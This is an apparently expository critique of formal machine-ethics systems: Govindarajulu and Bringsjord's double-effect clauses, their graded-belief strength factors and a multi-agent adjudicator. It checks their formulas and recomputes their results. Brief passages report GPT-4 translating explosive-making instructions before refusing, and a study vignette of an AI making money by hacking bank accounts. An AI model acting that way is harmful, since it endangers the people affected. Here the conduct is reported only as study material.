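Unlike the group's 2006 rule, F1 and F3b can be satisfied by a timeout, because they only require that no proof is found. A machine will also pass F1 if its programmers forgot to enter a prohibition.

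For F2, a function μ assigns a utility to each fluent, or condition of the world, at each moment. The machine then adds up the effects of the action from the next moment to some horizon H:

Σ (from y = t + 1 to H) [ sum of μ(f, y) for the fluents α initiates − sum of μ(f, y) for the fluents α terminates ] > γ

Starting something good or ending something bad raises the total. In the 2017 experiments, a person's death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5. Suppose an action kills one person and saves two. At each moment, the death contributes −1 and the two averted deaths contribute +2, for a net of +1. This calculation counts the averted deaths as "terminated", although neither of the two people has died yet. Without them, the total would be negative and the action would fail.

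The total also depends on the horizon, because the sum runs over moments. It is 1 after one moment and 100 after a hundred, so with a long enough horizon this action's total will exceed any finite γ. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a longer horizon as giving a stronger version of the doctrine, which is true of F3b and F4 because they must hold at every moment up to H. But a longer horizon makes F2 easier to satisfy whenever the net effect is positive.

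F4 needs a definition of "means", which the event calculus lacks. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose deleting every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, then checking whether the good effect still comes about. The bad effect was a means if the good effect no longer comes about, and only a side effect if it does. In their example, a window would not break without the stone thrown at it.

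The formulas printed for F1 and for "means" don't match the explanations beside them. The F1 formula has an extra negation, so it would reject actions that are provably allowed. The formula for "means" keeps the statements it should delete. A prover given these formulas would apply the wrong tests, but the published results fit the explanations, so the software presumably follows the explanations too.

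### Two runaway trolleys

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their clauses on two cases from a 2007 study of moral judgment by Marc Hauser and colleagues. In both, a trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who cannot get out of the way. In the first case, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person, P3. In the second, the agent has no switch but can push P3 onto the track, which will stop the trolley and kill P3.

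The machine starts with the premise that, in this situation, it ought to ensure that neither P1 nor P2 dies. It also knows that it is in this situation and believes that it has this obligation. One of DCEC's schemata turns an obligation that an agent has and recognizes into an intention, so the prover derives that the machine intends P1 and P2 to survive, which satisfies F3a. The premises don't yield an intention that P3 die, so F3b also holds.

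Only the second case violates F4. If we delete everything about P3 from the first case, the switch still diverts the trolley and P1 and P2 live. If we delete P3 from the second case, nothing stops the trolley, so P3's death counts as a means and the push is impermissible.

| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the background knowledge | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate doing nothing | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
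| Time to simulate the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| F1, F3a and F3b | Hold | Hold |
| F4 | Holds (0.49 s) | Fails (0.055 s) |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took 0.57 seconds for both cases together. The machine's verdicts matched those of most people, though its designers had supplied the duty to save P1 and P2. They would have preferred to derive that duty from something more basic, but they point out that people in such experiments are also told to save the pair.

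The clauses about intention did not distinguish the two cases, because the agent has the same intention in both. This matters for the doctrine of triple effect, the philosopher Frances Kamm's proposal to allow harm as a means so long as the agent does not intend it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their formalization also covers this doctrine, but dropping F4 and keeping the other clauses would permit the machine to push P3.

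Much therefore depends on the test for means, which the paper calls "far from perfect". According to the paper, the test becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object. This is common in medicine. For example, a vaccination leaves a patient with a sore arm and immunity to a disease. The soreness doesn't produce the immunity, but deleting every statement about the patient also removes the immunity. The test therefore classes the sore arm as a means, and F4 forbids the vaccination.

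The test can also be too lenient. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes guns controlled by ethical software. In one simulation, the software locks an attacker's gun because killing innocent people would prevent the victims from achieving their goals. In the other, it allows a shot that kills the attacker and saves four law enforcement officers, because the doctrine permits this. ShadowProver reached the first verdict in under a second and the second in three seconds. Under the 2017 test, the attacker's death is only a side effect, because the officers would also be safe if there were no attacker. Yet shooting him is how they are saved. Many people would accept the verdict, but probably not that reason for it.

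### Harm that falls on the agent itself

A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades fails F4, because the harm to him is a means of saving them. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe an extended doctrine, DDE*, that can permit such acts. Its fourth clause forbids using bad effects as a means unless the agent knows that they affect only itself. The first two clauses also change, requiring only that the agent believe that the action isn't forbidden and that its net benefit is large enough.

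The exception covers the soldier but not someone who shoves him onto the grenade, a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Shelly Kagan. The same person dies and the same people live, but the shover uses someone else. The exception also does not cover a soldier who knows that a fragment will wound a comrade, even though the comrade's wound is only a side effect.

The agent also has to know that the one who will be harmed is *itself*. A robot could know that only the robot in bay three will be harmed without realizing that it is that robot, and then it would not be choosing to sacrifice itself. Philosophers call this kind of belief about oneself *de se*, and expressing it takes a special term for the agent as it thinks of itself, in addition to its name. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* describes a version of DCEC that can represent such statements. But Govindarajulu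 and colleagues sketch their proof algorithm for a small calculus that cannot, so the algorithm does not yet cover the clause that motivated the extension.

### Who sets the numbers?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that a utility function exists and note that learning one may be very hard. Their function leaves out injury, fear and the destruction of a hospital ward. They also don't defend 0.5 as the right threshold. Critics have long complained that the doctrine's demand for a "proportionate" benefit is vague, and that the real justification comes from the further principles used to judge proportion. A numerical threshold removes the vagueness, but the choice of number still has to be justified.

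In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel let the machine be uncertain about utilities and learn from what people praise or punish. In their toy example, a robot doesn't know whether baking a cake is good or whether killing three people is good. Under a utilitarian principle, it starts out 50% confident that killing is permissible. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone punish a killing, its confidence falls to 20%. The method reduces the need to enter fixed values by hand, but people still chose the starting probabilities and how much each observation should count.

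Even with perfect numbers, F1 to F4 leave out the traditional doctrine's requirement that an agent achieve the good effect without the bad one if it can, and otherwise try to keep the harm small. Suppose the machine in the server room could sound an alarm and wait a minute for the technician to leave. Releasing the gas at once could still satisfy all four clauses, because none of them compares the action with an alternative. F5, which requires that the action be unavoidable, might have excluded it. But F5 involves reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord found too hard to formalize.

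### Does the machine have intentions to check?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject the idea that a machine's intentions can be read off the function it maximizes. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes something close to this for the law, treating an AI system's objective function as direct evidence of purpose. But winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, and few intend to do it, because they know it is out of reach. Also, in the trolley cases, a function that subtracts one point for each death gives switching and pushing the same score, so it does not distinguish a means from a side effect.

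Their clauses instead require access to the machine's intentions and prohibitions. This is easy for a planning program, which receives an explicit goal. They consider it impossible for a "black box", where only the inputs and outputs are visible. One could ask such a system what it intends, but would have to trust the answer. With language models, it is also unclear which answer to trust. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a conversational model may assert one thing and then contradict it, with no separate actions to show which it "really" believes.

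A behavioural test may avoid this problem. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have reason to act as it does if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance would not do so if the money were coming regardless, so he intends to get the money. He would still burn it down if his neighbour's car were certain to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

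Ward and colleagues tried this test on GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognized the material until the user named it, or that the added sentence may have changed the model's priorities.

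Their test clears the agent who pushes P3 in the trolley case. If P3 were going to die anyway, the agent would still have to push P3 to save the others, so the agent does not intend the death itself. The agent intends P3's body to stop the trolley. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness: a harm can be so closely tied to a person's means that denying they intended it seems evasive. The deletion test in F4 avoids the problem here by removing P3 altogether, rather than just the death.

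In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. They have not yet validated the scores, and an adjudicator could not tell from a high average whether the machine intended a particular death.

People's impressions of a machine's intentions are not much help either. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the system more than the user, and about a quarter of their explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability. But people are more inclined to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If a person enters the machine's intentions by hand, their disapproval of the result may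 influence what they enter.

For a planning program, "intends" can just mean "has as its goal", so the clauses can apply even if AI systems lack the kinds of agency people ascribe to them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that they have such agency. The clauses are a useful test of how the program pursues its goals, but meeting them doesn't show that it has the sort of will Aquinas had in mind.

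### Whether the principle is right

Lindner and colleagues programmed three principles into one system and gave it the case of a care robot that lies to an elderly man, telling him it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He becomes healthier as a result. Their utilitarian principle permits the lie, and so does their Pareto principle, which rules out an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. Their version of double effect forbids it, because the man's false belief is the means to his health. Each verdict follows correctly from its principle, so logic gives no way to choose between them. Lindner and colleagues think a robot should treat such disagreement as a reason to hesitate and ask a person.

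Bringsjord and colleagues accept the limit, and promise recommendations that are ethically correct only "relative to underlying ethical principles". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give two reasons for choosing double effect, that many legal systems use it and that the participants in Hauser's study followed it whatever their background. These are better reasons to expect people to find the machine's verdicts familiar than to think the verdicts right, and they also cite an experiment in which people judged a robot in such a dilemma differently from a human. Some philosophers also hold that an agent's intentions bear on how well it deliberated but not on whether its act was permissible. If they are right, F3a and F3b belong in an assessment of the machine, and the adjudicator should leave them out when deciding about the gas.

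### Emotion, consciousness and moral agency

Another objection is that morality depends on emotion, which a prover lacks. Mistreating people is wrong partly because they suffer, and we grasp this through empathy. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that there is no good reason to think artificial agents have emotions, but also none to think logic cannot capture the structure of emotions. Capturing that structure seems enough for an adjudicator. To count a patient's fear as a harm, it needs a formula about fear and a utility for it, but the 2017 utility function includes neither.

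A prover's lack of emotions may help. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that inducing emotions in seven language models reversed up to 20% of their yes-or-no moral judgments. Positive emotions made actions seem more acceptable to the models, and negative emotions had the opposite effect. A prover's verdict depends only on the formulas it receives, whatever the mood of the text they came from.

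Bringsjord and colleagues concede that machines have no subjective experience, but they again distinguish having something from describing it. Einstein may have had a feeling for simultaneity, for example, but relativity can still be written in formal logic. They plan to add their own axioms for "cognitive consciousness" to the adjudicator.

The last of these objections is that a machine whose ethics are fixed in its operating system is an ethical "zombie" rather than a moral agent. Bringsjord and colleagues answer that they do intend to build moral agents, and that if the lack of experience makes them zombies, "then so be it". They take the careful reasoning of mathematicians as their model, rather than the way people ordinarily think. That is a reasonable standard for checking a proof, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when a machine correctly applies a badly chosen γ.

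## How is the strength of a belief graded?

A clause in an ethical principle either holds or fails, but a machine can have strong or weak grounds for believing that it holds. A clear thermal image is a better reason to think that the server room is occupied than a blurred one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Strength Factors*, give each of an agent's beliefs a grade from 1 to 5, which they call a strength factor. They wanted grades that users could understand, because studies have found that laypeople struggle with raw probabilities. They write B³(a, t, φ) for "agent a believes φ at time t with grade 3". Their system covers one agent's beliefs, though the group later built a version for an adjudicator that hears from several agents.

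### Chisholm's five grades

The grades come from Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher known for his work on what justifies belief. Chisholm recognized three attitudes to a statement: believing it, disbelieving it (believing its negation) and withholding judgment. The theist, the atheist and the agnostic respectively take these attitudes to the statement that God exists.

Chisholm's definitions rest on a single relation, "more reasonable than", which compares two attitudes for a given person at a given time. He left it undefined but explained it through the duties to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* gives the example of seeing a small furry animal with a tail, too far away to identify. Believing that it is a dog is more reasonable than disbelieving it, but withholding judgment is more reasonable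 than either.

In the table, the grades and conditions are those of the 2017 paper, and the examples come from Chisholm and his commentators.

| Grade | Name | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | Withholding φ is not more reasonable than believing it | That thing is red (seen in odd lighting) |
| 2 | Some presumption in favour | Believing φ is more reasonable than disbelieving it | The Pope will be in Rome on 5 October five years from now |
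| 3 | Beyond reasonable doubt | Believing φ is more reasonable than withholding it | The President is in Washington today (we saw him there yesterday) |
| 4 | Evident | Grade 3, and any belief that is more reasonable is certain | There is a cat on the roof |
| 5 | Certain | Grade 3, and no belief is more reasonable | I seem to see a cat on the roof |

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 formula for "evident" requires only that *some* statement ψ meet the condition "if believing ψ is more reasonable than believing φ, then ψ is certain". This requirement is always met, because ψ can be φ itself, and believing φ is not more reasonable than believing φ. They clearly meant "for every" ψ, as in Chisholm's *Knowledge and Belief* (1976).

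Even with the right formula, "evident" is a narrow grade. Only a certainty can outrank an evident belief, so any two evident beliefs that fall short of certainty must tie. Dascal and Amir, in *Inadequacies of Chisholm's Definitions of the Evident*, credit this point to a critic named Wasserman. This restriction makes the grade unstable for a machine that ranks beliefs by probability. Suppose its beliefs have probabilities of 1, 0.99 and 0.98. The one at 0.99 can be evident, but the one at 0.98 cannot. If the machine then acquires an unrelated belief with a probability of 0.995, the belief at 0.99 stops being evident, although the evidence for it hasn't changed.

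### Does a higher grade imply the lower ones?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state a theorem that a belief with any grade also has all the lower grades. To shorten the proof, we say that one attitude "beats" another if it is more reasonable.

1. Certain implies evident. If nothing beats believing φ, then nothing short of a certainty does.
2. Evident implies beyond reasonable doubt, by definition.
3. Beyond reasonable doubt implies some presumption in favour. Suppose believing φ beats withholding but doesn't beat disbelieving. The system assumes that one of believing and disbelieving always beats the other, so disbelieving wins. It then beats withholding too, because the relation is transitive. Both φ and its negation are now beyond reasonable doubt, which a consistency condition forbids.
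4. Some presumption in favour implies acceptable. Suppose believing φ beats disbelieving it, but withholding beats believing. The system assumes that whenever believing beats disbelieving, it also beats *not believing*. But to withhold is to believe neither φ nor its negation, and the system assumes that a conjunction beats something only if each of its parts does. So not believing φ also beats believing it, which is a contradiction.

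The Pope example is a counterexample to the last step. The Pope is in Rome on most days, so believing the prediction is more reasonable than disbelieving it. But a lot can happen in five years, so withholding judgment is even more reasonable. The prediction therefore has some presumption in its favour but is not acceptable. For this reason, Chisholm ranked "acceptable" above "some presumption in favour", the reverse of the order in the 2017 paper.

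The assumptions in steps 3 and 4 also imply that withholding is never the most reasonable attitude. Either believing or disbelieving is always more reasonable than the other, and by step 4 withholding is not more reasonable than whichever of the two that is. An agent would have to favour heads or tails for a fair coin, and an agent relying on the microphone that picks up only fan noise would have to favour one answer about the server room. Chisholm called such cases "counterbalanced". In the third edition of his *Theory of Knowledge*, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite, "counterbalanced" is the midpoint of a scale of 13 categories, as Dębowski lists them.

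Swapping the two lowest grades would repair the theorem without ruling out withholding. "Beyond reasonable doubt" implies "acceptable" because two attitudes can't each be preferable to the other. "Acceptable" implies "some presumption in favour" by a principle of Chisholm's that Dascal and Amir quote: believing is preferable to disbelieving unless withholding is preferable to believing.

### Three tests a program can apply

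Chisholm's duties are too loose to program. Someone could fulfil one version of them, according to an objection in *Classical Chisholmian Internalism*, by thinking about as many truths of the form n + 1 > n as possible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord replace the duties with three clauses for deciding whether φ is more reasonable than ψ, given the agent's background knowledge Γ:

1. If both statements have probabilities, the more probable one is more reasonable.
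2. If at least one has no probability, but the agent can prove both from Γ, the one with the cheaper proof is more reasonable.
3. If at least one has no probability and the agent can't prove both, the one that requires the smaller change to Γ is more reasonable.

For the third clause, the agent may add a set of statements Θ to Γ and remove a set Λ. The distance to φ is the size of the smallest change that works:

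δ(Γ, φ) = min π(Γ, Γ ∪ Θ − Λ), where Γ ∪ Θ − Λ is consistent and proves φ

Here π measures how much two sets of statements differ. If Γ already proves φ and is consistent, the distance is zero.

The clause about probabilities compares statements, while the grades compare attitudes such as believing and withholding. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state no rule for moving from one to the other. If φ is more probable than its negation, they take believing φ to be more reasonable than disbelieving it, which gives φ grade 2. But withholding has no probability to compare with, so a belief at 0.51 and a belief at 0.999 both reach grade 2, and they set no threshold for grade 3.

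Proof costs are meant for statements such as "Jack believes that φ", for which precise probabilities are hard to find. The cost might be the length of the proof, the time taken to find it or the number of different symbols in it. Preferring short proofs makes sense for people, who are more likely to make a mistake in a long one, but less so for a program that checks every step. This preference also means that a conclusion with a higher proof cost than its premises is less reasonable than they are, so it can't be certain even when they are.

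The distance clause also lets the agent rank statements it knows are false. If it didn't rain last week, "it rained last week" and "the moon is made of cheese" both have probability zero, but the first would require a smaller change to what we know. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hope to use such rankings when a machine explains what would have happened if it had acted differently.

They also apply the clause to a murder. A detective is certain that either Alice or Bob did it, that the killer owned the gun at the time, and that Alice owned it earlier. To prove that Alice did it, the detective need only add that the gun didn't change hands. To prove that she didn't, the detective has to add some event, such as a sale, that made Bob the owner. The second addition is more complex, so there is some presumption in favour of Alice's guilt. If the detective becomes certain that the gun didn't change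 hands, her guilt is beyond reasonable doubt.

This result depends on which additions the detective may consider. Adding the short statement "Bob owned the gun at the time of the murder" would clear Alice, and it is about as small an addition as "the gun didn't change hands," which convicts her. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord exclude the statement about Bob by assuming that their two additions are the only ones allowed.

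The clauses can also rank statements in a circle. Suppose an agent can prove none of these three:

| Statement | Probability | Distance from Γ |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 10 |
| Y | 0.6 | 2 |
| Z | None | 5 |

X beats Y because X is more probable. Y beats Z, and Z beats X, because in each case the winner has the smaller distance. Since the relation is transitive, X beats itself, which the system forbids. The paper doesn't tie distances to probabilities, so it doesn't rule out this combination of values.

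### Carrying grades through an inference

Once an agent has graded beliefs, it needs to grade what follows from them. The 2017 rule gives a conclusion the lowest grade among its premises:

*From B^s1(a, t1, φ1), …, B^sm(a, tm, φm), and a proof of ψ from φ1, …, φm, infer B^min(s1, …, sm)(a, t, ψ), for any later t, provided that the highest and lowest grades differ by at most u.*

The default value of u is 2. Whatever the agent perceives, it believes at grade 5. Chisholm was stricter and reserved certainty for how things *appear* and for some truths of logic and mathematics.

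Suppose the machine in the server room has three beliefs:

| Belief | Grade |
|---|---|
| The gas suffocates any person without breathing apparatus | 5 |
| The warm shape in the room is a person | 3 |
| The warm shape has no breathing apparatus | 2 |

Together they imply that the gas will suffocate whoever is in the room. But the highest and lowest grades differ by 3, so the rule doesn't allow the inference.

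The machine can still infer in two steps that the gas will suffocate the warm shape. The grades 5 and 3 differ by 2, so it may combine the beliefs with those grades to infer "if the warm shape has no breathing apparatus, the gas will suffocate it" with grade 3. This grade differs by only 1 from that of the remaining belief, which has grade 2, so the machine may then infer that the gas will suffocate the shape, with grade 2. Whether u blocks a conclusion therefore depends on the order in which the machine combines its premises.

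### A trillion lottery tickets

The limit u matters most in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's treatment of the lottery paradox. Suppose an agent knows that a fair lottery has a trillion tickets and that exactly one will win. The agent therefore believes that some ticket will win. But ticket 1 is less likely to win than a door from a passing 747 is to hit you when you next step outside. You rationally believe that no door will hit you, so the agent may rationally believe that ticket 1 will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. Combining these beliefs, the agent concludes that no ticket will win.

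Kelp (2017), in *Lotteries and justification*, describes the lottery paradox as a conflict among three plausible claims: we may justifiably believe what is highly probable, we may justifiably believe the conjunction of things we justifiably believe, and we may not justifiably believe a known contradiction. Henry Kyburg, who devised the paradox, gave up the claim about conjunctions. Kelp gives up the claim about high probability, because some versions of the paradox don't need the other two.

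Govindarajulu and Bringsjord try to keep a limited form of all three. The agent is certain of the lottery's rules, so "some ticket will win" has grade 5. Each ticket is more likely to lose than to win, so "this ticket will lose" has grade 2 for every ticket. By the minimum rule, "no ticket will win" also has grade 2. The agent now has contradictory beliefs, but their grades differ by 3, so it can't combine them and derive arbitrary statements.

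Beliefs with grades 5 and 2 are too far apart to combine directly. But the paper's own theorem implies that a belief with grade 5 also has grade 4, which is close enough to grade 2 to combine. The agent can therefore derive any statement with grade 2.

Letting each belief enter an inference only at its highest grade does not prevent the explosion. Suppose the agent also believes, with grade 3, that it is raining. It can then infer "some ticket will win and it is raining" with grade 3, and this conjunction is close enough to "no ticket will win" for the explosion to occur. The consistency requirement in the group's later graded calculus prevents this.

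That requirement doesn't remove the conflict between the beliefs. By the theorem, "some ticket will win" has grade 2 as well as grade 5, so believing it is more reasonable than disbelieving it. "No ticket will win" also has grade 2, so disbelieving that some ticket will win is more reasonable than believing it. The relation is asymmetric, so these comparisons can't both be true. By the clause about probabilities, the second is wrong, because the probability that no ticket will win is zero. The error came from the minimum rule, which gave an impossible statement grade 2 because it follows from a trillion nearly certain statements with that grade.

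### Ten rooms that are probably empty

The same thing can happen without a trillion tickets. Suppose one release of gas floods ten server rooms. For each room, the machine believes that it is empty, with a probability of 0.9 and grade 3. The minimum rule then gives "all ten rooms are empty" grade 3. If the rooms are independent of one another, the probability of this is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So the machine treats "nobody is in danger" as beyond reasonable doubt even though there is about a 65% chance that somebody is in one of the rooms. The grade stays the same as rooms are added, while the probability that all are empty falls to 0.53 with six rooms and 0.48 with seven.

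In *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, Pollock defends the minimum rule, which grades a conclusion by its weakest premise, against Kyburg's complaint that it ignores the loss of probability when uncertain premises are combined. Pollock doubts that justification behaves like probability. A mathematical truth has a probability of 1 whether or not anyone can prove it, but nobody was fully justified in believing Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it. An agent can also multiply probabilities only if it knows that the statements are independent. "P and Q" and "Q and P" are obviously equivalent, and so not independent, but other equivalences are harder to spot, and no algorithm can detect all of them. Pollock argues that an agent has to grade its conclusions quickly while it reasons, so it can't wait for such checks.

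This is a good reason not to multiply the probabilities automatically, but it isn't a reason to use the minimum. If the relationship between the rooms is unknown, the probability that all ten are empty could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. It is 0.9 if the rooms always empty together, perhaps because everyone leaves at six. The minimum rule always assumes this best case, which makes it a poor choice for a safety check. The worst case is just as quick to compute by adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 1, which here gives 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0. This method counts the same doubt twice if two premises are the same statement in different words, but that error makes the machine more likely to keep the gas off.

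Pollock's work suggests another remedy. When two people independently report that it is raining, his reasoner can use information about joint testimony as a further argument. A machine could likewise use the joint probability of 0.35 as an argument that the ten rooms are probably not all empty. The 2017 system, though, has no rule for which result takes priority when the probabilities and the minimum rule disagree.

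Using probabilities throughout would avoid the error, but an adjudicator seldom has the numbers this requires. A full set of probabilities for ten yes-or-no statements whose connections are unknown takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 numbers. If some statements are about what the door counter believes the camera believes, somebody would have to record how often such beliefs occur together. An engineer could do this for a few sensors, but hardly for people.

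Bringsjord and colleagues add in their 2024 paper that people rarely reason with probabilities and usually go wrong when they have to. They cite the Linda problem, in which many people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The minimum rule has a milder form of this flaw, because it gives a conjunction the same strength as its weakest part rather than a lower one.

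Some accounts still rely on underlying probabilities. *Reasoning without the conjunction closure* defines confidence levels from probabilities, so that an agent can combine beliefs in ordinary cases without having to accept every conjunction. Leitgeb's *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons* gives reasons numerical strengths, which determine how far the odds of a belief should shift. These strengths add up when the reasons don't overlap. Both accounts need the numbers that the 2017 system was meant to do without.

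### What a programmer would still have to choose

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present their system as a work in progress. They don't specify the probability function, the cost of a proof or the measure of distance between sets of statements, and they consider choosing these one of the easier tasks left. But these choices can reverse a grade, as they could for Alice. They also don't argue for setting u at 2.

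They consider it harder to find the smallest change to Γ efficiently. Each candidate change has to leave the agent's knowledge consistent, and no program can always determine whether it does. The search would have to stop after a while and use the best change found so far, so a longer search could change the grade.

The inference algorithm is only a sketch. It turns "a believes that b believes Q" into a first-order formula for Q with an extra term that records who believes it and when. The program must then restrict how it replaces one name with another, or it will repeat the mistake about Moe and the knife. The paper reports no running times, and its examples are written arguments rather than experiments.

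Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's work on explanations for users is also at an early stage. A machine might first tell a user that believing φ is more reasonable than disbelieving it, then give the probability, proof or distance behind that judgment. They didn't test this on users, so it is unclear whether a layperson would find "some presumption in favour" easier to understand than "70%".

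## How does the adjudicator decide between conflicting reports?

The 2017 strength factors grade a single agent's beliefs, using probabilities, proofs and distances. An adjudicator also has to grade what other agents tell it. In 2021 Bringsjord and colleagues adapted the grades by basing them on which agents believe a statement, deny it or withhold judgment. They worked through one scenario where two drones and a radar disagree about who is inside a building.

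### Four reports about a former hospital

A NATO squad receives intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital building to prepare an attack on civilians. Civilians may still be inside, and the squad wants to know whether it may destroy the building. Its adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, which Bringsjord and colleagues divide into five clauses. They treat four as settled. Blowing up a structure is not forbidden in itself, whereas using biological weapons would be. Two other clauses depend on the intentions of whoever destroys the building, and prior knowledge can settle whether the harm would be a means to the benefit. The remaining clause, ρ2, requires the net benefit to exceed a threshold γ.

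To decide whether ρ2 holds, the adjudicator needs to know whether anyone inside is planning an attack and whether everyone inside is a non-civilian:

∃p (Inside(p, building) ∧ PlanningAttack(p)) ∧ ∀p (Inside(p, building) → ¬Civilian(p))

If both parts are true, destroying the building has a utility of γ. If the building is empty, the utility is 0, and if there are civilians inside, it is −γ, whether or not there are attackers too. Strictly, even the best case fails ρ2, which requires *more* than γ, but Bringsjord and colleagues clearly mean it to pass. Destroying an empty building would not prevent an attack, so an empty building fails ρ2, just as a building full of civilians does.

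The reports arrive in this order:

1. A high-altitude drone scans the building and detects nobody. It knows that it is a state-of-the-art machine built for such scans, so it deduces that nobody is inside. The adjudicator infers that this drone believes ρ2 fails.
2. A low-altitude drone scans someone walking through a doorway, which triggers a bug. The drone reports a person who is both inside and not inside. The adjudicator infers that it withholds judgment about ρ2.
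3. A soldier brings a wall-penetrating radar, which detects two people near a desk who seem to be assembling a weapon. The radar agent concludes that they are planning an attack and so are not civilians. The adjudicator infers that it believes ρ2 holds.
4. The squad patches the low-altitude drone and sends it back. Through a window, the drone sees that the men are civilians and that the supposed weapon is a car engine. The adjudicator infers that it believes ρ2 fails.

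Bringsjord and colleagues track how strongly the adjudicator believes that ρ2 *fails*, on a scale from 1 to 4. They set this belief at level 3 after the first report, 2 after the second, 1 after the third and 3 again after the fourth. Since the adjudicator ends with a level 3 belief that one of the clauses fails, it concludes that the doctrine does not permit the squad to destroy the building.

### How the adjudicator assigns a level

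Like the 2017 grades, the levels depend on whether one attitude is more reasonable than another. The adjudicator now settles this by looking at the attitudes of the other agents. Let Θ and Ω each stand for either "believes" or "withholds". Bringsjord and colleagues define the comparison for an agent a at time t as follows:

*Θ(a, t, φ) is at least as reasonable as Ω(a, t, ψ) if and only if a believes at t that, for every agent aᵢ with Ω(aᵢ, t, ψ), there is an agent aⱼ with Θ(aⱼ, t, φ).*

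They then define the four levels:

| Level | Condition for the adjudicator's belief in φ |
|---|---|
| 1 | It believes that at least one other agent believes φ |
| 2 | Level 1, and believing φ is more reasonable than withholding |
| 3 | Level 2, and believing φ is more reasonable than believing not-φ |
| 4 | It believes that every agent believes φ |

Levels 2 and 3 are in the opposite order in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 grades, where the comparison with believing not-φ comes first.

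Level 1 also has a new meaning. In the 2017 system, a belief had grade 1 if withholding judgment was not more reasonable than believing. Now one other agent's belief is enough, so when two agents disagree, φ and not-φ both have level 1. The 2017 system had a consistency condition that prevented a statement and its negation from having the same grade.

The new levels also give no weight to the adjudicator's own observations. If the machine that controls the fire gas had its own camera and saw someone in the server room, its belief that the room is occupied would not even reach level 1 until another agent agreed. The 2017 grades could cover such observations, but Bringsjord and colleagues don't explain how to combine the two systems.

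### Recomputing the levels

The published levels do not follow from the published definition. The recalculation below is not in the paper.

Taken literally, the definition keeps the level at 3 throughout. After the first report, the high-altitude drone believes that ρ2 fails. When another agent withholds or disagrees, the definition requires an agent that believes ρ2 fails, and the high-altitude drone meets that requirement. The definition does not require a different believer for each opponent, so one drone could match any number of opposing agents. By the same reasoning, the statement that ρ2 *holds* also reaches level 3 once the radar has reported, and the adjudicator ends up believing both sides equally.

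Bringsjord and colleagues also summarize the definition informally, writing that, everything else being equal, an agent finds φ more reasonable than ψ if it believes that more agents believe φ than ψ. Here "more" has to mean strictly more, because if a tie were enough, the level would again be 3 after every report.

The next table shows a strict head count on the statement that ρ2 fails, first with levels 2 and 3 in the 2021 order and then in the 2017 order.

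| After report | Believe ρ2 fails | Withhold | Believe ρ2 holds | Published level | Literal definition | Head count, 2021 order | Head count, 2017 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. High-altitude drone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2. Faulty low-altitude drone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Radar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Repaired low-altitude drone | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

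Only the last column matches the published levels. The second report shows why the order matters. One agent believes that ρ2 fails, one withholds and none believes that ρ2 holds, so believing beats disbelieving by one to zero but ties with withholding. That is enough for level 2 in the 2017 order, but in the 2021 order the tie blocks both level 2 and level 3. The researchers most likely worked out their table by counting agents and using the 2017 order, then wrote a definition that does neither.

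Matching the table also depends on how the adjudicator treats agents that haven't reported yet. After the first report, the low-altitude drone and the radar are still silent. If silence counted as withholding, withholders would outnumber believers two to one, and the level would be 2 rather than 3. If the adjudicator ignored silent agents, every remaining agent would believe that ρ2 fails, and the level would be 4. To get 3, the adjudicator has to leave silent agents out of the comparisons but include them when it checks for unanimity. That policy may be sensible, but Bringsjord and colleagues don't state it.

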